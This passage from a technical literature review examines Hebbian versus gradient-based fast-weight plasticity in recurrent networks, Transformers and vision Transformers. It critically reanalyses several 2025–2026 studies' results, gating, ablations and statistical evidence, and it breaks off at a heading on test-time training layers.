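If the inputs are uniformly distributed, one gradient step from zero at the best step size would leave a query error of about 0.54 with 10 examples and 0.37 with 20. This step is also the Hebbian sum of answers times inputs. The Hebbian network's errors were close to both figures, and the gradient network's were lower. The agreement is only suggestive, because the Hebbian results varied considerably between runs and Duan and colleagues did not examine what the fast weights stored. The gradient network was still far from the best possible solution, since ordinary least squares would reduce the query error to about 0.02 with 20 examples.

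### Why the gradient rule did better on regression

Duan and colleagues attribute the results to what each task requires. Hebbian updates are enough to store direct associations, such as the one between a cue and its reward. Regression requires the network to infer a mapping from the examples, which they think depends on coordinated changes across layers. Hebbian updates cannot coordinate these changes because they send no feedback to lower layers.

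The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. A direct test would be to apply the gradient rule to the output layer alone, where it is Hebbian, and see whether its advantage disappears. Linear regression also doesn't need several layers to change at once, since the delta rule can solve it with a single layer. A lack of error correction may have held the Hebbian network back on that task. The gradient rule has no built-in error term either, but the slow weights could compute an error and place it in the extra outputs, and backpropagation would then carry it to the layers below.

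The two rules tied on cue-reward recall, but the gradient rule did better on regression. The amount of feedback does not explain this difference, because in both tasks the answers appear in the input during the first part of the episode and the training loss covers every step. The gradient rule's lead on regression may also depend on the architecture, since the Hebbian rule was slightly ahead on regression when Chaudhary put both rules into Transformers.

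### What the gate contributes

Duan and colleagues recorded the gate while trained LSTMs copied 20 numbers after a delay of 40 steps. The gate was large while the numbers arrived and fell quickly to almost zero during the delay, which protected the stored content. A constant gate of 0.05 would erase 5% of the fast weights at each step, leaving 13% after 40 steps. Networks with a variable gate did better than those with a fixed one under both rules.

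The separate learning rates also helped. On the cue-reward task, random initial values of α worked better than a single global rate. The gradient rule benefited from its extra outputs, and four were enough.

The norm cap kept training stable. When Duan and colleagues raised max_norm from 1 to 100 on the copying task, gradients exploded in three of four runs. Training also takes a lot of memory, because the outer loop has to store the fast weights from every step. On the cue-reward task, the gradient rule trained about 20% more slowly than the Hebbian rule.

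### AutoHebb: a gate that receives feedback

Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, combined Hebbian plasticity with a gate that receives explicit feedback. A feedforward network answers a question with two possible answers. A small control network then receives the activity of the main network's last hidden layer, along with a 1 if the answer was right or a 0 if it was wrong. Its output m, which can be positive or negative, scales the Hebbian update:

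P(t+1) = λP(t) + ηm · h_out h_inᵀ

P is the fast part of a layer's weights, and h_in and h_out are the layer's input and output activities. The network has no recurrent connections, so only the fast weights can carry information from one question to the next.

In the ranking task, eight items have a hidden order. The network learns from 20 questions about neighbouring items and then has to compare items it has never seen together. In the grouping task, it has to infer which items belong to the same group. In the linking task, it learns two separate rankings and then sees a pair that joins them. The table shows accuracy on the inferred answers, where guessing gives 50%.

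| Learner | Ranking (%) | Grouping (%) | Linking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two control signals | 98.6 | 93.3 | 97.6 |
| AutoHebb, one control signal | 90.4 | 94.5 | 91.8 |
| Hebbian, no control signal (better of two versions) | 87.8 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| ANML (gradient steps with neuromodulation) | 70.2 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| MAML (gradient steps) | 69.7 | 50.2 | 62.1 |

Levine and colleagues conclude that Hebbian plasticity, neuromodulation and metalearning are all essential to these results. The evidence for neuromodulation is clearest in the grouping task; in the ranking task, the difference between one control signal and none is within the margin of error. The comparison with ANML and MAML is less informative about Hebbian updates, because those methods differ from AutoHebb in several other ways. When an episode switched from ranking to grouping without a cue, AutoHebb with two control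 signals scored 87.7% on ranking and 77.2% on grouping. The better Hebbian network without a signal scored 71.6% and 51.9%.

AutoHebb receives feedback after every question during learning. Because there are only two possible answers, this feedback always reveals the correct one. AutoHebb's success therefore shows that Hebbian plasticity can also work well with dense feedback.

To find out how the networks solve the ranking task, Levine and colleagues reduced them to a single linear layer. The control signal depended mainly on whether the answer was right, so they set it to zero after a correct answer and to a negative constant after a wrong one. If y is the output for an input x, the change after a mistake is

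ΔP = −ηyxᵀ

This is a Hebbian update with its sign reversed, and it is also the delta rule with a target of zero. Each item is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, so a pair of items has a squared length of 2d. After the update, the same pair produces y(1 − 2ηd). With η = 1/d, this is −y, the correct answer. A Hebbian rule can therefore correct errors if the gate receives feedback.

After normal training on the ranking task, Levine and colleagues presented one pair 100 more times. The control signal fell to zero within about 20 presentations, and answers about other pairs hardly changed. With the same repetition, ANML and another gradient-based learner dropped to chance on some pairs.

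## Transformers with added plasticity: sparse and dense feedback

A recurrent network without fast weights can store an episode only in its hidden activities, whereas a Transformer already has a growing list of keys and values. Chaudhary tested whether plasticity still helps a Transformer by adding Duan and colleagues' two rules to small decoder-only models. Most language models use this design, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Chaudhary concluded that the better rule depends on how dense the feedback is, but the experiments are too short and vary too many things at once to establish this.

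### Fast weights in the feed-forward layers

Chaudhary added fast weights to both matrices of each block's MLP, and these start every episode at zero. Earlier tokens change the fast weights, so the MLP can respond differently to the same vector later in an episode. The attention matrices have only slow weights.

The updates and the gate η(t) follow Duan and colleagues' formulas, with two differences. The internal loss multiplies the outputs by a trained square matrix instead of giving each output a single trained weight, and the output layer is not plastic. In the recurrent networks, the gradient rule was almost the same as the Hebbian rule only in the output layer, so in the Transformers the two rules differ in every plastic layer.

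The networks have two blocks with four attention heads each. For most tasks, a token's vector has 128 numbers and each MLP has 256 hidden units, which makes 131,072 fast weights in total. For images, the vector size and the number of hidden units both double.

An image-classification episode has 80 steps, with five labelled images, one per class, followed by 75 unlabelled images (the queries) to classify. At each step, the network receives an embedding of the image (a vector computed by a small convolutional encoder), the label or zeros in its place, and a flag that marks queries. It uses its current fast weights to produce a guess at the class, a gate signal and four extra numbers for the internal loss. The plasticity rule then updates the fast weights, even on queries, so 75 of the 80 updates come from steps without a label. After the last step, the outer loop computes the loss on the queries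 and adjusts the slow weights once.

Training was very short. The table compares it with that of Duan and colleagues, who used batches of 64 episodes.

| Task | Inner updates per episode | Training episodes, Chaudhary | Training episodes, Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 31 | 100 | 640,000 |
| Cue-reward | 10 or 20 | 400 | 1,280,000 |
| CIFAR-FS images | 80 | 400 | 2,560,000 |
| Omniglot characters | 80 | 400 or 500 | Not tested |
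| Regression | 20 | 750 | 640,000 |

Two rows of the table list alternatives because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. On the copying task, Duan and colleagues' networks received more episodes in their first two outer-loop steps than Chaudhary's received in all of training.

### Results on the five tasks

Chaudhary trained every network three times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the three runs.

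| Task and measure | Gradient | Hebbian | No plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, recall accuracy | 0.745 ± 0.011 | 0.727 ± 0.007 | 0.721 ± 0.025 |
| Copying, loss | 0.352 ± 0.021 | 0.345 ± 0.009 | 0.415 ± 0.105 |
| Cue-reward, query loss | 0.064 ± 0.020 | 0.065 ± 0.036 | 0.053 ± 0.020 |
| CIFAR-FS, accuracy (%) | 27.4 ± 3.8 | 31.9 ± 1.7 | 28.9 ± 2.8 |
| Omniglot, accuracy (%) | 20.1 ± 1.2 | 23.7 ± 2.8 | 19.2 ± 2.0 |
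| Regression, query error | 1.589 ± 0.038 | 1.546 ± 0.064 | 1.997 ± 0.266 |

Most of these networks had learned little. Guessing among five classes gives 20%, so on Omniglot two of the three networks were at chance and the Hebbian one was barely above it. Duan and colleagues did not test on Omniglot because models easily get near-perfect scores on it. On CIFAR-FS, their plain recurrent network with Hebbian updates and the same type of image encoder reached 55.5%.

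In the regression task, the network must learn a linear function of three inputs plus a constant, and ten noisy examples are more than enough to determine the four coefficients. If the coefficients have a variance of 1 and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in the original task, a network that always answered zero would have an error of 2. The non-plastic Transformer's error was 1.997, so it had probably learned nothing about the functions. Plasticity reduced the error by about a fifth.

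In the cue-reward task, rewards lie between 0 and 1. If they are evenly spread, always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.083. The best of the three networks reached a loss of 0.053.

The copying scores are harder to interpret. The paper's appendix describes sequences of five symbols from a vocabulary of ten, but according to the main text, the data and losses follow Duan and colleagues, who used random numbers between −1 and 1 and squared error. If the loss is squared error on such numbers, a network that always answered 0 would have a loss of 0.333, lower than that of any of the three Transformers.

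### The proposed pattern

Chaudhary proposes that gradient updates suit dense feedback and Hebbian updates suit sparse feedback, and that plasticity is unnecessary when an episode contains little to remember.

The best case for using gradient-based plasticity with dense feedback and Hebbian plasticity with sparse feedback rests on how each rule uses targets. When nearly every step has a target, the network gets steady information about how its outputs should change. A gradient-based rule can backpropagate this information through several layers to adjust them together, and can assign credit across long delays. When only a few steps have a target, there is little to backpropagate, and a rule that keeps changing the weights adds noise to them. A Hebbian rule can instead store each labelled example in a single update and then leave it unchanged. When an episode contains only a few simple associations,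 neither kind of update helps enough to be worth using.

On the surface, the results fit this. The gradient rule had the best recall on copying, which Chaudhary classes as a dense-feedback task. The Hebbian rule was ahead on image classification and regression, which Chaudhary classes as sparse. The non-plastic network had the lowest loss on the cue-reward task. In practice, this favours gradient plasticity for continuous or graded feedback, such as sequence prediction, and Hebbian plasticity for a handful of labelled examples.

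Chaudhary also reports the gate's average value under each rule. Under the gradient rule, it was 0.084 on copying, 0.093 on cue-reward, 0.115 on regression and 0.116 on CIFAR-FS. Under the Hebbian rule, it was hundreds of times smaller, between 0.00023 and 0.00043 on the three tasks with exact figures. Chaudhary interprets this to mean that gradient updates run all the time, while Hebbian updates switch on briefly when a labelled example arrives.

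### What the gates show

A simpler explanation may be that the network had not learned to use its gate after a few hundred episodes. The gate is 0.2 times a sigmoid, which returns about 0.5 before training, so an untrained gate is about 0.1. The gradient rule's averages are all close to this value.

The small Hebbian values could come from the norm cap, which shrinks the gate when the raw update is large. A normalised vector of 128 numbers has a norm of about 11, and with typical initial weights the 256 hidden activities have a norm of about 9. Their outer product has a norm of about 100, so the cap alone would reduce an untrained gate from 0.1 to about 0.001. The other plastic matrices lower it further. This rough estimate is close to the reported values without assuming any learned gating.

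Chaudhary plots the Hebbian gate per training epoch. This averages over the steps within an episode, so the plots can't show whether the gate opens around labelled examples. Plotting the gate against those steps, as Duan and colleagues did for copying, would show this.

The cap may still have affected the results, because the gate also controls forgetting. If the gate stays at 0.116, the fast weights lose half their content in fewer than six steps. By the last of the 75 image queries, about one ten-thousandth of what the network wrote for the labelled images would remain. At a gate of 0.0001, more than 99% would remain. The Hebbian rule's lead on images could therefore come from slower forgetting, and a gradient rule with a lower gate might match it. Chaudhary instead attributes the gradient rule's weaker accuracy to overfitting to sparse supervision, although neither inner rule receives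 the correct labels as an error signal.

### How large the fast weights were

Chaudhary also measured the norm of the fast matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), because gate values do not show how much a rule changes the network. The norm was 0.0068 for the Hebbian rule and 0.000023 for the gradient rule.

The paper gives no norm for the slow matrices, but their dimensions allow an estimate. Chaudhary used PyTorch, whose default initial weights would give starting norms between about 6 and 13, depending on the matrix. If 10 is typical, the norm of the Hebbian fast weights was about 1/1,500 of the slow norm, and that of the gradient fast weights about 1/430,000. Duan and colleagues used much smaller initial weights, which would give a starting slow norm near 0.4 and fractions of about 1/60 and 1/17,000.

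A small matrix can have a larger effect than its norm suggests if it is aligned with its input. For an input of 128 numbers, perfect alignment multiplies the relative effect by about 11. With perfect alignment and slow weights of norm 10, the Hebbian fast weights could change a layer's output by just under 1%, and the gradient fast weights by about 0.0025%.

If the reported norms are typical, the gradient rule left almost nothing in memory, so its small lead in copying recall probably has another cause, such as chance. However, Chaudhary writes in the discussion of copying that the Hebbian rule had slightly lower norms than the gradient rule, while the later figures make its norms about 300 times higher. Setting the fast weights to zero just before the queries would have shown directly whether the trained networks relied on them.

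### The ablations and the depth test

Two ablations were meant to show what each rule depends on. For the gradient rule, Chaudhary removed the four extra outputs that help shape the internal loss. Copying recall fell from 0.745 to 0.735, and the loss rose from 0.352 to 0.362. Recall moved in the expected direction, but the change in loss is well within the spread between runs.

For the Hebbian rule, Chaudhary set η₀ to zero, and accuracy on CIFAR-FS fell from 31.9% to 29.6 ± 3.2%. Chaudhary concluded that Hebbian updates depend critically on adaptive gating. But η₀ multiplies the whole gate, so setting it to zero stops the fast weights from changing and removes all plasticity. A test of adaptive gating would compare it with a constant gate above zero. The ablated network should perform like the non-plastic baseline, which scored 28.9%. The 0.7-point difference between them is therefore a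 measure of noise, and it is about a quarter of the apparent effect of Hebbian plasticity.

The depth test extended the copying networks to eight layers. Gradient plasticity became unstable after about 3,000 steps. The fast-weight norms rose above 100, especially in the deepest layers, and recall fell below the baseline. Hebbian networks stayed stable, with a recall of 0.729 ± 0.015, almost the same as in the smaller model. Chaudhary recommends about four layers for gradient plasticity unless it has safeguards such as gradient clipping or frozen upper layers. The test does not directly address the effect of feedback, because the task was the same throughout.

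### Whether feedback explains the order of the rules

Chaudhary calls an improvement reliable if it exceeds the pooled standard deviation and the order is the same in every run. The table applies the first condition to the two plasticity rules. Checking the second would require results from individual runs, which the paper does not list.

| Measure | Better rule | Gap | Pooled standard deviation |
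|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, recall accuracy | Gradient | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Copying, loss | Hebbian | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Cue-reward, query loss | Gradient | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-FS, accuracy | Hebbian | 4.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Omniglot, accuracy | Hebbian | 3.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Regression, query error | Hebbian | 0.043 | 0.053 |

Three of the six gaps meet the condition, but it is lenient. With three runs per rule, a conventional t-test at the 5% level needs a gap of about 2.3 pooled standard deviations, and the largest here is about 2. The best evidence for the Hebbian rule is that it was ahead on both image datasets. The evidence for the gradient rule is one measure on one task, and the other measure of that task favors the Hebbian rule. Chaudhary writes that gradient plasticity had the lowest copying loss, but the Hebbian loss was lower (0.345 against 0.352).

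The regression result matters most for the pattern because it conflicts with earlier work. Chaudhary states that the rules rank in the same order in Transformers as in recurrent networks. On CIFAR-FS, the Hebbian rule ranks first in both, but the gradient rule falls from second in recurrent networks to last in Transformers. On regression, the Hebbian rule had the lower error in Transformers, while the gradient rule had the lower error in recurrent networks, most clearly in LSTMs.

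The raw errors of the two studies, which the paper shows side by side, are not comparable because Chaudhary used functions with fewer inputs, did not scale them, and averaged the error over only the queries. Their rankings of the rules can still be compared. Both versions of the task give the network the answer at every example but not at the queries, so if sparse feedback favours Hebbian updates, it should have done so in the recurrent networks too.

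More fundamentally, feedback density varies only between tasks in these experiments. Copying also differs from image classification in its delay, inputs, training length and whether the network must generalise to new examples. A plasticity rule won on only one dense task, so any of these differences could explain the result as well as feedback density could. The labels "dense" and "sparse" also don't match the number of answers or the coverage of the training loss, as the first comparison of the four tasks showed.

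The other half of the pattern, the amount of information per episode, has a similar problem. Chaudhary estimates that the five cue-reward pairs contain about 11 bits and calls this low, but describes the information in a classification episode as high. Five labels can be assigned to five classes in 120 ways, which is less than 7 bits. The network must also store something about the images, but the cue-reward task likewise requires it to store something about the cues.

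Levine and colleagues' experiments with feedforward networks provide a partial check, because they give feedback after every training question. In their linking task, a Hebbian network without a control signal did much better than ANML, a gradient-based learner. In another test, the network learned to group items, then saw four trials that placed a new item in a group. On questions about the new item, the Hebbian network scored 57.1% and ANML scored 73.6%. The order reversed even though both tests gave feedback at every step and introduced the new relation in four trials. The learners differ in more than their update rule, so the comparison doesn't explain the reversal, but it shows that feedback density alone poorly predicts which learner does better.

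### When slow weights are enough

Chaudhary suggests that plasticity didn't help on the cue-reward task because static weights can memorise the small set of associations seen in training. But each episode has new cues and rewards, so there is no fixed set to memorise. If the non-plastic network recalled anything, it did so through attention, which has access to the earlier pairs. That would mean attention made fast weights unnecessary for this task.

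*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026 as *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, examines when slow weights can replace learning from context. It starts from biology, where a species can evolve a fixed trait if its environment stays the same for generations, while a changing environment favours individuals that can adapt during their lives, provided they get reliable cues. For example, the water flea *Daphnia* grows a protective helmet only when it detects chemicals from predators.

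In one task, Ku and colleagues gave each of 1,623 handwritten characters a label of 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labelled characters, one of which matches the query. A Transformer can copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its slow weights. They varied how often the labels changed during training and how often the labels in the prompt were correct. They then tested the network on prompts labelled independently of the current training labels, and measured whether its answers followed the prompt or the slow weights. A second task used sine waves, with ten noisy examples per prompt. The full study included 819 training runs of 50,000 steps each.

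When the task kept changing and the prompt was reliable, the networks learned from the prompt. As the task became stable, they shifted towards using their slow weights, almost completely so with sine waves. But if the character labels in the prompt were always correct, the networks kept using the prompt even when the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that using context is easy for a Transformer, or that memorising 1,623 labels is too hard.

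By this standard, all of Chaudhary's tasks favour learning from context, because the answers change with each episode and the examples are correct or nearly so. Differences in predictability therefore cannot explain why plasticity appeared to help on some tasks but not on the cue-reward task.

Ku and colleagues also found that a network can switch between relying on its slow weights and relying on the prompt during training. With moderately stable sine waves, it relied on slow weights at first and learned to use the prompt later. With stable character labels, it used the prompt first and gradually shifted to its slow weights. The strategy that was easier to learn came first, regardless of which worked better in the end. When the researchers made the labels easier to memorise by cutting the number of characters to 100, the network started with its slow weights instead. A ranking of methods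 after a few hundred episodes may therefore show which is easiest to learn. In Ku and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate warmed up over the first 1,000 steps, which is longer than any of Chaudhary's training runs.

### An experiment that would decide

A proper test would keep one task and vary the share of steps with an answer. Few-shot regression is a good choice because the two studies' results on it conflict. Each episode could have 40 inputs, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% come with their answers, followed by a fixed set of queries. Researchers would train the Hebbian, gradient and non-plastic networks until their errors stopped falling, with learning rates tuned separately for each rule and perhaps ten runs per condition. If Chaudhary is right, the Hebbian rule should have lower error when answers are rare, and the gradient rule should have lower error when they are common.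 If one rule has lower error throughout, the pattern doesn't hold for that task.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Giving fewer answers also gives the network less information, so a second series should keep the number of answers fixed and add unlabelled steps between them. A third should keep the input the same and vary how many steps the training loss covers, because a loss that covers few steps may affect the result only by making the slow weights harder to train. Erasing the fast weights before the queries would confirm that the networks use them.

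No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run this experiment. Work from 2026 on Hebbian modules in vision Transformers, such as *Where to Bind Matters* and *Adaptive Hebbian Memory Routing in Vision Transformers for Few-Shot Learning*, concerns where to place the modules and how to control them.

*Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) offers some indirect support for the idea that gradient learning benefits from frequent targets. Its model infers a new task from a single episode, even with targets at only some steps. A comparison network without this ability had to retrain by gradient descent, and it needed more updates when feedback was sparse. The support is indirect because that network used the true targets to change its slow weights, whereas gradient plasticity uses an internal loss to change fast weights.

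*In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fan, Rosu and colleagues, 2025) has the closest design. It gave Transformers 100 points per episode and varied how many had labels. The points lay on a curved surface, such as a cylinder, and their labels depended on their distance along the surface from a random centre. The first part of the network used all the points to infer the shape of the surface. The second part, designed to match gradient descent, used the labelled points to predict the remaining labels. On cylinders, accuracy reached about 90% once a quarter of the points had labels. After training only on simple surfaces, the network was also more than 62% accurate on sequences of generated images with three labels per hundred images, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two labels.

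A learner built around gradient descent can work with very sparse labels if it also learns from the unlabelled inputs. A single Hebbian layer that stores labels as values cannot learn from unlabelled inputs, because they have a value of zero and add nothing to its weight matrix. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning (2025)* attributes this ability in Transformers to depth, which lets them use the labelled examples to fill in missing labels.

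Fan and colleagues did not compare plasticity rules, and their results cannot replace such a comparison. The second part of their network usually had one layer, which performs one gradient step. If its estimate starts at zero, this step is a Hebbian sum of the labels' deviations from their average. Their design also changes two kinds of feedback at once, because adding labels to the input reduces the number of unlabelled points that the training loss covers. With three labels, the loss applies to 97 points, and with 50 labels it applies to 50.

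## Hebbian modules in vision Transformers: where plasticity is placed

Chaudhary placed fast weights in the MLPs of every block and did not test other positions. Money, Penchala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where to Bind Matters* that position determines whether Hebbian fast weights help. In their character recognition experiments, adding twelve modules throughout a network lowered its accuracy, while adding one module at the end of a different network slightly raised that network's accuracy. However, the networks differed in more than the position of the modules. Each module's memory also connects only the parts of a single image.

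### The Hebbian module

A vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The module computes a key, a value and a query for each of the N tokens. It adds up their outer products and limits every entry of the sum to between −δ and δ:

A = clip((v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_Nk_Nᵀ)/√N, −δ, δ)

It then writes A into a fast matrix M and scales M to a norm of about 1:

M ← λM + ηA

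M ← M/(‖M‖ + ε)

The decay λ and the write strength η are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To read the memory, the module multiplies M by the token's query, then multiplies each entry of the result by a gate between 0 and 1 computed from the token. Layer normalisation rescales the output, and the network adds it to its activations. Apart from the clipping, scaling and gating, this is linear attention in which every patch can read what every other patch wrote.

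M starts at zero each time the network processes an image, and the module writes to it once, so the term λM is zero and the decay has no effect. The write strength also has almost no effect, because it multiplies all of A and the scaling then divides it out.

Money and colleagues draw conclusions from the trained values of λ and η. They take λ ≈ 0.880 to mean that the memory lasts about eight token steps, but the module writes all tokens at once. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.881, so λ may have stayed at its starting value. They also take the low, nearly uniform η in ViT and DeiT to mean that the modules suppressed themselves, but a low η cannot suppress them because the scaling cancels it.

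### A classifier that already learns from examples

All the networks, with or without the module, use a classifier that Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. The network computes an embedding of each image. The classifier averages the embeddings of each class's labelled examples to get a prototype c, and assigns a new image with embedding f to the class with the nearest prototype. The negative squared distance is

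−‖f − c‖² = 2c · f − ‖c‖² − ‖f‖²

The last term is the same for every class, so the classifier is a linear layer with weights 2c and bias −‖c‖² for each class, as Snell and colleagues point out. Its weights are recomputed in every episode as a sum of outer products, with the embeddings as keys and the labels as values, divided by the number of examples per class. The "non-Hebbian" baselines therefore already contain a simple Hebbian memory that links images to labels.

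This memory works very well on the Omniglot characters, on which Chaudhary's plastic Transformers stayed near chance. Snell and colleagues used a small convolutional network and reached 98.8% accuracy with one example for each of five classes, and 99.7% with five. The new study's best results with the same numbers of examples are 96.2% and 99.2%, although Snell and colleagues trained differently, adding rotated characters as extra classes and using episodes with 60 classes.

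### Accuracy with and without the module

Money and colleagues trained three networks from scratch on 1,298 characters and tested them on 162 others. They added a Hebbian module to each of the twelve equal-width blocks in ViT-Small and DeiT-Small. Swin-Tiny merges neighbouring patches in four stages, and they added a single module after the last stage. The table shows accuracy with five classes per episode.

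| Network | Modules | 1 example (%) | 3 examples (%) | 5 examples (%) | 10 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | None | 94.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| ViT | 12 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| DeiT | None | 94.1 | 97.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| DeiT | 12 | 87.2 | 93.8 | 95.3 | 96.5 |
| Swin | None | 95.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Swin | 1 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

In Swin, the module helped with one and five examples but hurt with three and ten. The four differences average less than 0.1 points. Money and colleagues call the gains modest and inconsistent, and they ran each network with only one random seed.

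The ViT and DeiT results give some indication of how much a second run might differ. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, gave DeiT the same architecture as ViT, apart from an extra token for learning from a teacher network. DeiT differed mainly in its training method, but here both networks are trained the same way, so they are close to repeat runs. Without modules they tied on one example, but with modules they differed by 3.2 points, about ten times Swin's gain.

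The accuracy losses in ViT and DeiT are larger and appear at every number of examples. They shrink as examples are added, and Money and colleagues suggest that the modules interfere most when the prototypes are least stable. But all the networks are near 100% accuracy by then, and the modules increased ViT's error rate by a larger factor with ten examples (2.2) than with one (1.6).

### Whether the memory links images

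The module that Money and colleagues define in their equations does less than the one they describe, a memory for the whole episode that binds characters to classes. M has a separate copy for each image in a batch, so nothing stored from a labelled example is available when the module processes a new image. The module also never receives the labels. The published algorithm uses them only when the classifier averages the embeddings, which the network has already computed.

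The experiment therefore tests whether an extra path between an image's patches improves the image's embedding. All learning from the labelled examples happens in the prototype classifier, which is the same with and without the module.

An earlier design, described in *Metalearning with Hebbian Fast Weights* (Munkhdalai and Trischler, 2018), did store labels. It was a convolutional network with one layer of fast weights, just below the output. For each labelled image, the layer added to its fast weights the outer product of the image's representation and a random vector that stood for its label. For a new image, the layer returned a blend of these label vectors, which the output layer translated into a class. On Omniglot with one example for each of five classes, this network was 99.4% accurate over five runs. A version in which a trained network converted loss gradients into fast weights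 reached 98.3%.

Putting such a layer near the output makes sense because its keys should be finished representations that differ between classes. Munkhdalai and Trischler did not compare this placement with fast weights in lower layers, so their results support the design but do not show that this position is best.

### Is position the cause?

Money and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the harm. Attention has to learn stable representations, but a Hebbian module in every block keeps changing them. Early blocks also contain only simple visual features, which do little to distinguish characters. In Swin, the module receives complete, normalised features.

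The researchers don't report results for the same network with the module in different positions. When the module moves from every block to the end of the network, the architecture also changes from ViT or DeiT to Swin, the number of modules falls from twelve to one, and the added parameters fall from 6.3 million to 1.8 million. Testing a ViT with one module after its last block would have separated the effect of position from that of architecture. The researchers say that separate modules at each stage of Swin made training unstable, but they give no accuracy for that version.

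The layer normalisation is another possible cause. It rescales whatever the module retrieves, so at the start of training each module in ViT adds a vector of length about 20 (the square root of 384, the network's width) to every token, even when the content is useless. Twelve such additions could disrupt training even if weaker ones in the same places would do no harm. The normalisation's learned scale could shrink them, but only gradually.

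Vision Transformers can train successfully with Hebbian writes in every block. *ViT³* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced attention with fast-weight layers throughout DeiT-Small. In one version, each layer had a single fast matrix and took one gradient step on the loss −vᵀWk, which adds a Hebbian sum over all patches to a trained starting matrix. This version reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 79.8% for the original DeiT-Small. A later version with more complex fast layers reached 81.6%. Training may have succeeded because these layers replaced attention instead of running beside it, or because the training set was about 50 times larger than the Omniglot one.

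Tandon and colleagues varied the number of fast-weight layers in a 24-block language model. The model kept up with full attention as texts grew longer when it updated the MLPs in its last six blocks, but not when it updated only the last one or three. Updating twelve brought little further benefit. This shows that a single fast-weight layer near the output can store too little when there is much to remember. The result does not carry over directly to character recognition, because their update is gradient-based and their task is long text.

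*Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a single fast-weight memory that layers at different depths share. This design did better than separate memories for each layer in language modelling and in generating new views of a scene, while using no more fast-weight storage.

### Adaptive routing

In June 2026, Mujawar and Amiri Golilarz followed up with *Adaptive Hebbian Memory Routing in Vision Transformers for Few-Shot Learning*. In this design, the labelled images write to a shared memory, and both the labelled and the new images read from it. This lets information pass between images, though the memory still stores no labels.

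A small network called the router controls each module. It averages the features of the labelled images and computes up to three numbers from the average: a gate for the module's output, the write strength and the decay. The modules sit after blocks 3, 6, 9 and 12 of ViT and DeiT, and at one location in Swin. Even in the version called "adaptive placement", the router controls only how much each module contributes, not where it writes. The table shows accuracy with one example for each of five classes.

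| Dataset and network | No module | Fixed module | Gate only | Write strength and decay | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, ViT | 95.42 | 89.99 | 94.90 | 94.92 | 95.48 |
| Omniglot, Swin | 96.14 | 96.74 | 96.63 | 96.92 | 96.94 |
| CIFAR-FS, ViT | 69.58 | 72.58 | 87.55 | 87.21 | 88.59 |
| CIFAR-FS, DeiT | 60.56 | 80.48 | 87.64 | 84.38 | 86.50 |
| CIFAR-FS, Swin | 52.52 | 74.03 | 81.19 | 81.09 | 81.38 |

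The Omniglot results for DeiT match those for ViT to the second decimal in all five versions, so they add no independent evidence.

On Omniglot, routing removed the harm in ViT but left it only 0.06 points above the plain network. The fixed version has a module in every block, while the routed versions have four, so the number of modules may explain the recovery. The version that controls only write strength and decay supports this reading. If each module writes once from zero, scaling cancels both numbers, and this version is in effect a fixed memory in four places. It still recovered almost all the lost accuracy. (The two numbers would matter if the labelled images wrote one after another, which the equations leave open.)

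In Swin, the fixed and routed modules are at the same location, which makes the comparison better. Full routing gained 0.20 points on Omniglot, which is too little to interpret without repeated runs.

The gains are much larger on the CIFAR-FS photographs, where the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. Even fixed modules in every block improved ViT and DeiT, which is further evidence that this placement does not always disturb learning. Routing added another 7 points in Swin, but the routed network had about 220,000 more parameters than the fixed one. That is roughly the size of three routers, whereas the difference on Omniglot matches one router, so the two Swin versions may have differed in more than adaptive control.

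### Gains over strong and weak baselines

The CIFAR-FS gains also start from weak baselines. In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (2022), a ViT-Small with ordinary prototypes and no Hebbian module reached 81.1% on the same task after pretraining on unlabelled ImageNet images and then training on few-shot episodes. Against that figure, the best routed ViT gains about 7 points instead of 19, and the best routed Swin gains almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the pretraining differed, but it suggests the modules partly made up for poorly trained embeddings.

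Better embeddings can have a larger effect than any of these modules. With five examples per class, pretraining raised the pipeline's score from 59.8% to 92.5% with the same architecture and classifier.

The routed networks' advantage also mostly disappeared on unfamiliar images. Mujawar and Amiri Golilarz tested the CIFAR-FS networks on Omniglot without further training. Full routing scored 2.2 points higher than the plain network in ViT and 2.0 higher in Swin, but 2.3 lower in DeiT. If the modules had learned a general way to use labelled examples, more of the advantage should have remained on Omniglot.

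When the embeddings already separate the classes, a new image usually lies closest to the right prototype, so an added memory has few errors to correct. The memory could help more if the relevant feature changed between episodes, for example if one episode grouped images by shape and the next by colour. A memory that stored the labels with the images could adjust the weight of each feature to suit the episode, while a fixed embedding keeps those weights the same.

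## Test-time training layers: is the inner loop really learning?

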